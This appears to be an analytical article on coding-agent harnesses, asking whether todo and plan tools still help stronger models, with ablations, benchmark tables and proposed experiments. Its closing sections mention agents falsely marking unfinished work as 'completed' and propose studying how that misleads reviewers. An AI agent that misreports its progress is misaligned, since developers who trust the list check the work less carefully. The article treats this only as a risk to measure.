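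The new default also affects weaker models, because Claude Code turns the tools off for any model whose name it doesn't recognise. A developer who connects a small open model therefore has to turn them on. In Fan's test, a small open model with 30B parameters was the only one that clearly solved more problems with planning.

### Other agents

In October 2025, OpenAI made Codex's equivalent, `update_plan`, available in every session through a code change titled *Enable plan tool by default*. It turned the tool off by default in version 0.152.0 on September 1, 2026, according to *Codex CLI v0.152.0* (Vaughan, 2026).

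*The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (Vaughan, 2026) attributes the change to how people used Codex, not to stronger models. Some teams had connected Codex to project trackers such as Jira, and the model sometimes updated the tracker, sometimes its own plan and sometimes both, so the two disagreed. In automated runs, nobody was reading the plan. Vaughan recommends keeping the tool on for long interactive sessions without an outside tracker, partly because the plan gives the model a short record of its progress after compaction.

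Turning the tool off also removes OpenAI's planning guidance from six prompts, including the one for compaction. Codex doesn't edit the user's instructions, so a project file may still include a request to update a plan with a tool the model no longer has.

Codex still keeps a long-term goal across turns and prompts the model to continue working on it. It also still passes on plans that the user has approved. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a November 13 fix that gives the new session the full plan when the user clears the context before work begins.

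GitHub's Copilot CLI has a similar plan mode. The agent asks about the scope and design of a job, and the user reviews the plan before the agent writes any code. GitHub (2026) says this catches misunderstandings early and keeps the user in control. A stronger model may ask better questions, but it still can't know a preference that the user hasn't mentioned. Plans that the user approves are therefore likely to stay useful longer than the model's own todo lists.

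### Which parts Anthropic removed

Anthropic's March 2026 post on long-running harnesses gives the most detailed account of removing parts of a harness as models improve. Its author, Prithvi Rajasekaran, built a harness that turned a request of one to four sentences into a complete application. A planner agent expanded the request into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator used the finished program and reported faults. The generator built one feature at a time in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it agreed with the evaluator on how to test the result.

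Rajasekaran tested this harness against a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, by asking each for a program to make video games. The full harness cost more than 20 times as much. The game in the single agent's version didn't respond to the controls, but Rajasekaran could play the one the harness produced.

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. He first removed a lot at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered. After that, he removed one component at a time and reviewed the effect.

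| Component | What it was for | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sessions with a handover file | Stopping the model from finishing early as its context filled | Removed with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | Dividing the work into manageable pieces | Removed with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | Finding faults in the running program | Kept, but moved to the end of the build |
| Planner | Turning a short request into a full specification | Kept, because the generator built fewer features without it |

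Opus 4.6 no longer needed help dividing up its work, but it still left some of it unfinished. In a test of the simpler harness, it built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints, but the evaluator found that the record button didn't capture sound and that users couldn't move clips along the timeline.

Rajasekaran judged the results by using the programs and reading the logs, and he reports no benchmark scores or repeated runs. His account shows that Opus 4.6 could complete a large job without sprints, but he doesn't describe a run with them, so they might still have improved the result.

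He concludes that the evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. Opus 4.6 could do more tasks alone than Opus 4.5, so fewer tasks required the evaluator, but it still helped with the hardest parts of a build.

### How an aid can start to do harm

An aid can become harmful as a model improves, even if the aid itself works as well as before. *TransHarness* (2026) explains that a change to a strong agent's harness has few failures to fix and many successes to spoil. If *p* is the pass rate without the aid, *r* the share of failures that the aid turns into successes, and *g* the share of successes that it turns into failures, then

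change in pass rate = (1 − p) r − p g

Suppose a reminder turns a fraction r = 10% of failures into successes and a fraction g = 4% of successes into failures. For a model that passes half its tasks, the pass rate rises by 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points. For a model that passes 90%, it changes by 1 − 3.6 = −2.6 points. The reminder stops helping at a pass rate of r / (r + g), or about 71%.

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) found a reversal of this kind in *REM*, where they gave coding agents notes from earlier jobs. For each of 99 bug-fixing tasks, their system searched 300 solved problems for a related one and had the agent first read a document of about 270 tokens on it. The document described the earlier bug's location and cause, and how an agent fixed it and checked the fix. In the full version of the system, if one of the agent's own checks failed, the harness also showed it the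 earlier edits for one turn.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full system raised the average pass rate over three runs from 24.9% to 27.6% and cut costs by 17%. The gain in pass rate could be due to chance (p = 0.22).

The researchers then compared five models. The three weakest, which solved at most 31.3% of the tasks without notes, gained between 1.0 and 4.1 points from the document. The two strongest lost between 2.0 and 9.1 points, depending on the model and the version of the system. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The losses remained when the correct earlier problem was chosen by hand, so a bad search alone doesn't explain them.

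Chen and colleagues suggest that the notes took the place of reasoning in models that would have found the bug themselves. The two strongest models still failed about half the tasks, so a lack of failures to fix does not fully explain the result.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks. Opus 4.8 solved eight fewer tasks with the notes. If it failed 11 tasks it had solved without them and solved 3 it had failed, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Both strong models did worse with all four versions of the notes, but the researchers compared every version with the same single run without notes. If that run scored unusually high by chance, all four versions would look harmful. Sonnet 4.5's gain from the document also shrank from 4.1 points in the first run to 2.0 over three runs.

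These notes also differ from a todo list or a reminder of the user's request because they describe a different problem. An old fix could mislead a strong model, but the model could still benefit from a reminder that the mobile app is unfinished.

### General ability or training in one harness?

A newer model may need no list because it is better at keeping track of work in general. It may also have learned the habits of a particular harness in training, and so behave as if the list were there. Luo showed, by training with reminders, that a small model can absorb an aid this way. The difference matters to a developer who plans to use the model in another harness, where those habits may not fit.

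*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested open models that other teams had trained on recorded agent sessions. The table shows pass rates on SWE-bench Verified for two models before and after training on sessions from the OpenHands harness.

| Harness | Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (used in training) | 25.2% → 49.7% | 29.0% → 52.6% |
| Claude Code | 26.8% → 46.0% | 23.2% → 44.2% |
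| OpenCode | 27.6% → 35.8% | 18.4% → 8.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% → 20.4% | 8.0% → 37.6% |

The trained Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, a drop that Liu and Han also cite. But the untrained version already scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent. Only the other 18 points or so are due to training, which raised the score by 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent.

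SWE-Lego's training, by contrast, helped even more in mini-SWE-agent, by 29.6 points, than in OpenHands. The model collapsed in OpenCode because OpenCode usually couldn't read the format of its tool calls. That is a serious problem for a developer, but it doesn't show whether the model had learned to plan in a particular way.

Thangarajah and colleagues believe that differences in planning explain much of the loss between harnesses. They acknowledge that the harnesses also differ in tools and context handling, and that the comparison can't separate these causes.

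Their own training experiment is more useful here because it measures the value of a plan before and after training. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful Claude Code sessions in which another model wrote a plan and then followed it. They tested the trained model with and without an instruction to write a plan first.

| Harness | Before training: no plan → own plan | After training: no plan → own plan |
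|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8% → 48.2% | 52.8% → 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% → 47.4% | 47.6% → 49.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% → 37.2% | 39.2% → 42.4% |

Training raised the model's score without a written plan by 10 points in Claude Code, but by only 1.6 and 3.8 points in the other two harnesses. In Claude Code, it also reduced the benefit of a written plan from 5.4 points to 3.0. A second version, trained only on the planning part of the sessions, did no better with a plan (53.2%) than without one (53.8%). In the other harnesses, a plan helped slightly more after training than before.

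We would expect this if the model had learned habits that suit Claude Code. But the benefit of having a plan changed by only a few points, which could be random variation between runs. The researchers also had no comparison model trained on successful sessions without plans, so practice at fixing bugs may account for some of the improvement.

*CoTrace* (2026) gives a clearer example of a model depending on its harness. After training on recorded sessions, one version of its model solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Lite in mini-SWE-agent, down from 34.7% before training. The trained model solved 35.0% in the harness developed alongside it. It ended 155 attempts without submitting a change in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 64 in its own harness.

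Training the model isn't the only cause of a poor fit between model and harness. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) left the models unchanged and used software to improve the harness for each one on computer security tasks. The harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points but raised Gemma-4-31B's by 24.5. Gemma's own harness raised its rate by 32.2 points. A model can therefore do badly in another model's harness because the instructions address weaknesses it doesn't have.

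For the newest Claude models, the evidence so far favours general ability, at least on short jobs. If Opus 5.5 relied on habits specific to Claude Code, it should have done much worse in mini-SWE-agent, which has a short prompt and no todo tool, but in Liu and Han's tests the difference was 2 points. Training could still play a role if Anthropic trained the model in many harnesses, since that would produce habits that work in all of them.

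### Reasons to keep the aids

Developers tend to give stronger models longer jobs. A model that no longer needs a list for a one-hour bug fix may still need one for a week-long project. Most tests in which planning made little difference used problems a human engineer could solve in under an hour. Rajasekaran expects the useful work on harnesses to move to harder tasks as models improve, not to shrink. The missing features in his music program support this, though the evaluator caught them by using the program, not by reading a list.

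Many developers also use cheaper models. OpenRouter gives access to models from many companies. According to Liu and Han, its second, third and fourth most used models by tokens in the month to September 20, 2026 were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, HY4-Preview and GLM-5.3-Flash. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI traffic, and a ranking by tokens favours models that people use for long agent sessions. Still, a harness designed only for the strongest models would suit many of its users badly. These three models are also much stronger than Fan's 30B model, so they may not gain as much from planning as it did.

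A visible todo list can help people even if it doesn't help the model. A developer who sees "Fix the login bug on the website" but no item for the mobile app can correct the agent at turn 2 instead of turn 40. That benefit doesn't appear in benchmarks where the agent works alone. But if an item is wrongly marked "completed", a developer who trusts it may check the work less carefully than one with no list.

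### A test that could settle the question

Claude Code and Codex both let developers switch their planning tools on and off, so it is easy to compare runs with and without a list. Researchers would also have to vary the harness and task length to find out why a list no longer helps. The table shows what should happen under each explanation when they remove the list from a strong model.

| Why the model seems not to need a list | Short tasks, familiar harness | Short tasks, unfamiliar harness | Long tasks, familiar harness |
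|---|---|---|---|
| It is better at tracking work in general | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| It learned the familiar harness's habits | No loss | Loss | No loss |
| The tasks were too short to need one | No loss | No loss | Loss |

Outsiders usually don't know which harnesses a company used in training, so the cleanest experiment would use an open model. Researchers could train two copies on the same tasks, one in a harness with a todo tool and one in a harness without it, then test each copy in both harnesses. The tasks should take many hours and include requests that arrive partway through, since a single request at the start gives the model less to keep track of.

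This would take more tasks than an ordinary ablation. To show that a list matters more in one harness than in the other, researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own noise. That roughly doubles the number of tasks:

N ≈ 2 × 7.84 d / δ<sup>2</sup>

If 13% of outcomes change in each comparison (*d*), detecting a 5-point difference in the list's effect (δ) would take about 800 tasks, and detecting a 3-point difference would take nearly 2,300. Each copy of the model would attempt every task four times, once for each combination of harness and list.

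Measuring how much a todo list helps people needs a separate experiment. Researchers could give developers recordings of agent sessions in which the agent forgot part of the request or falsely reported it as finished. Only half the developers would see the todo list. The researchers would measure how many faults each group found, how long it took, and how often a false "completed" led someone to approve unfinished work.
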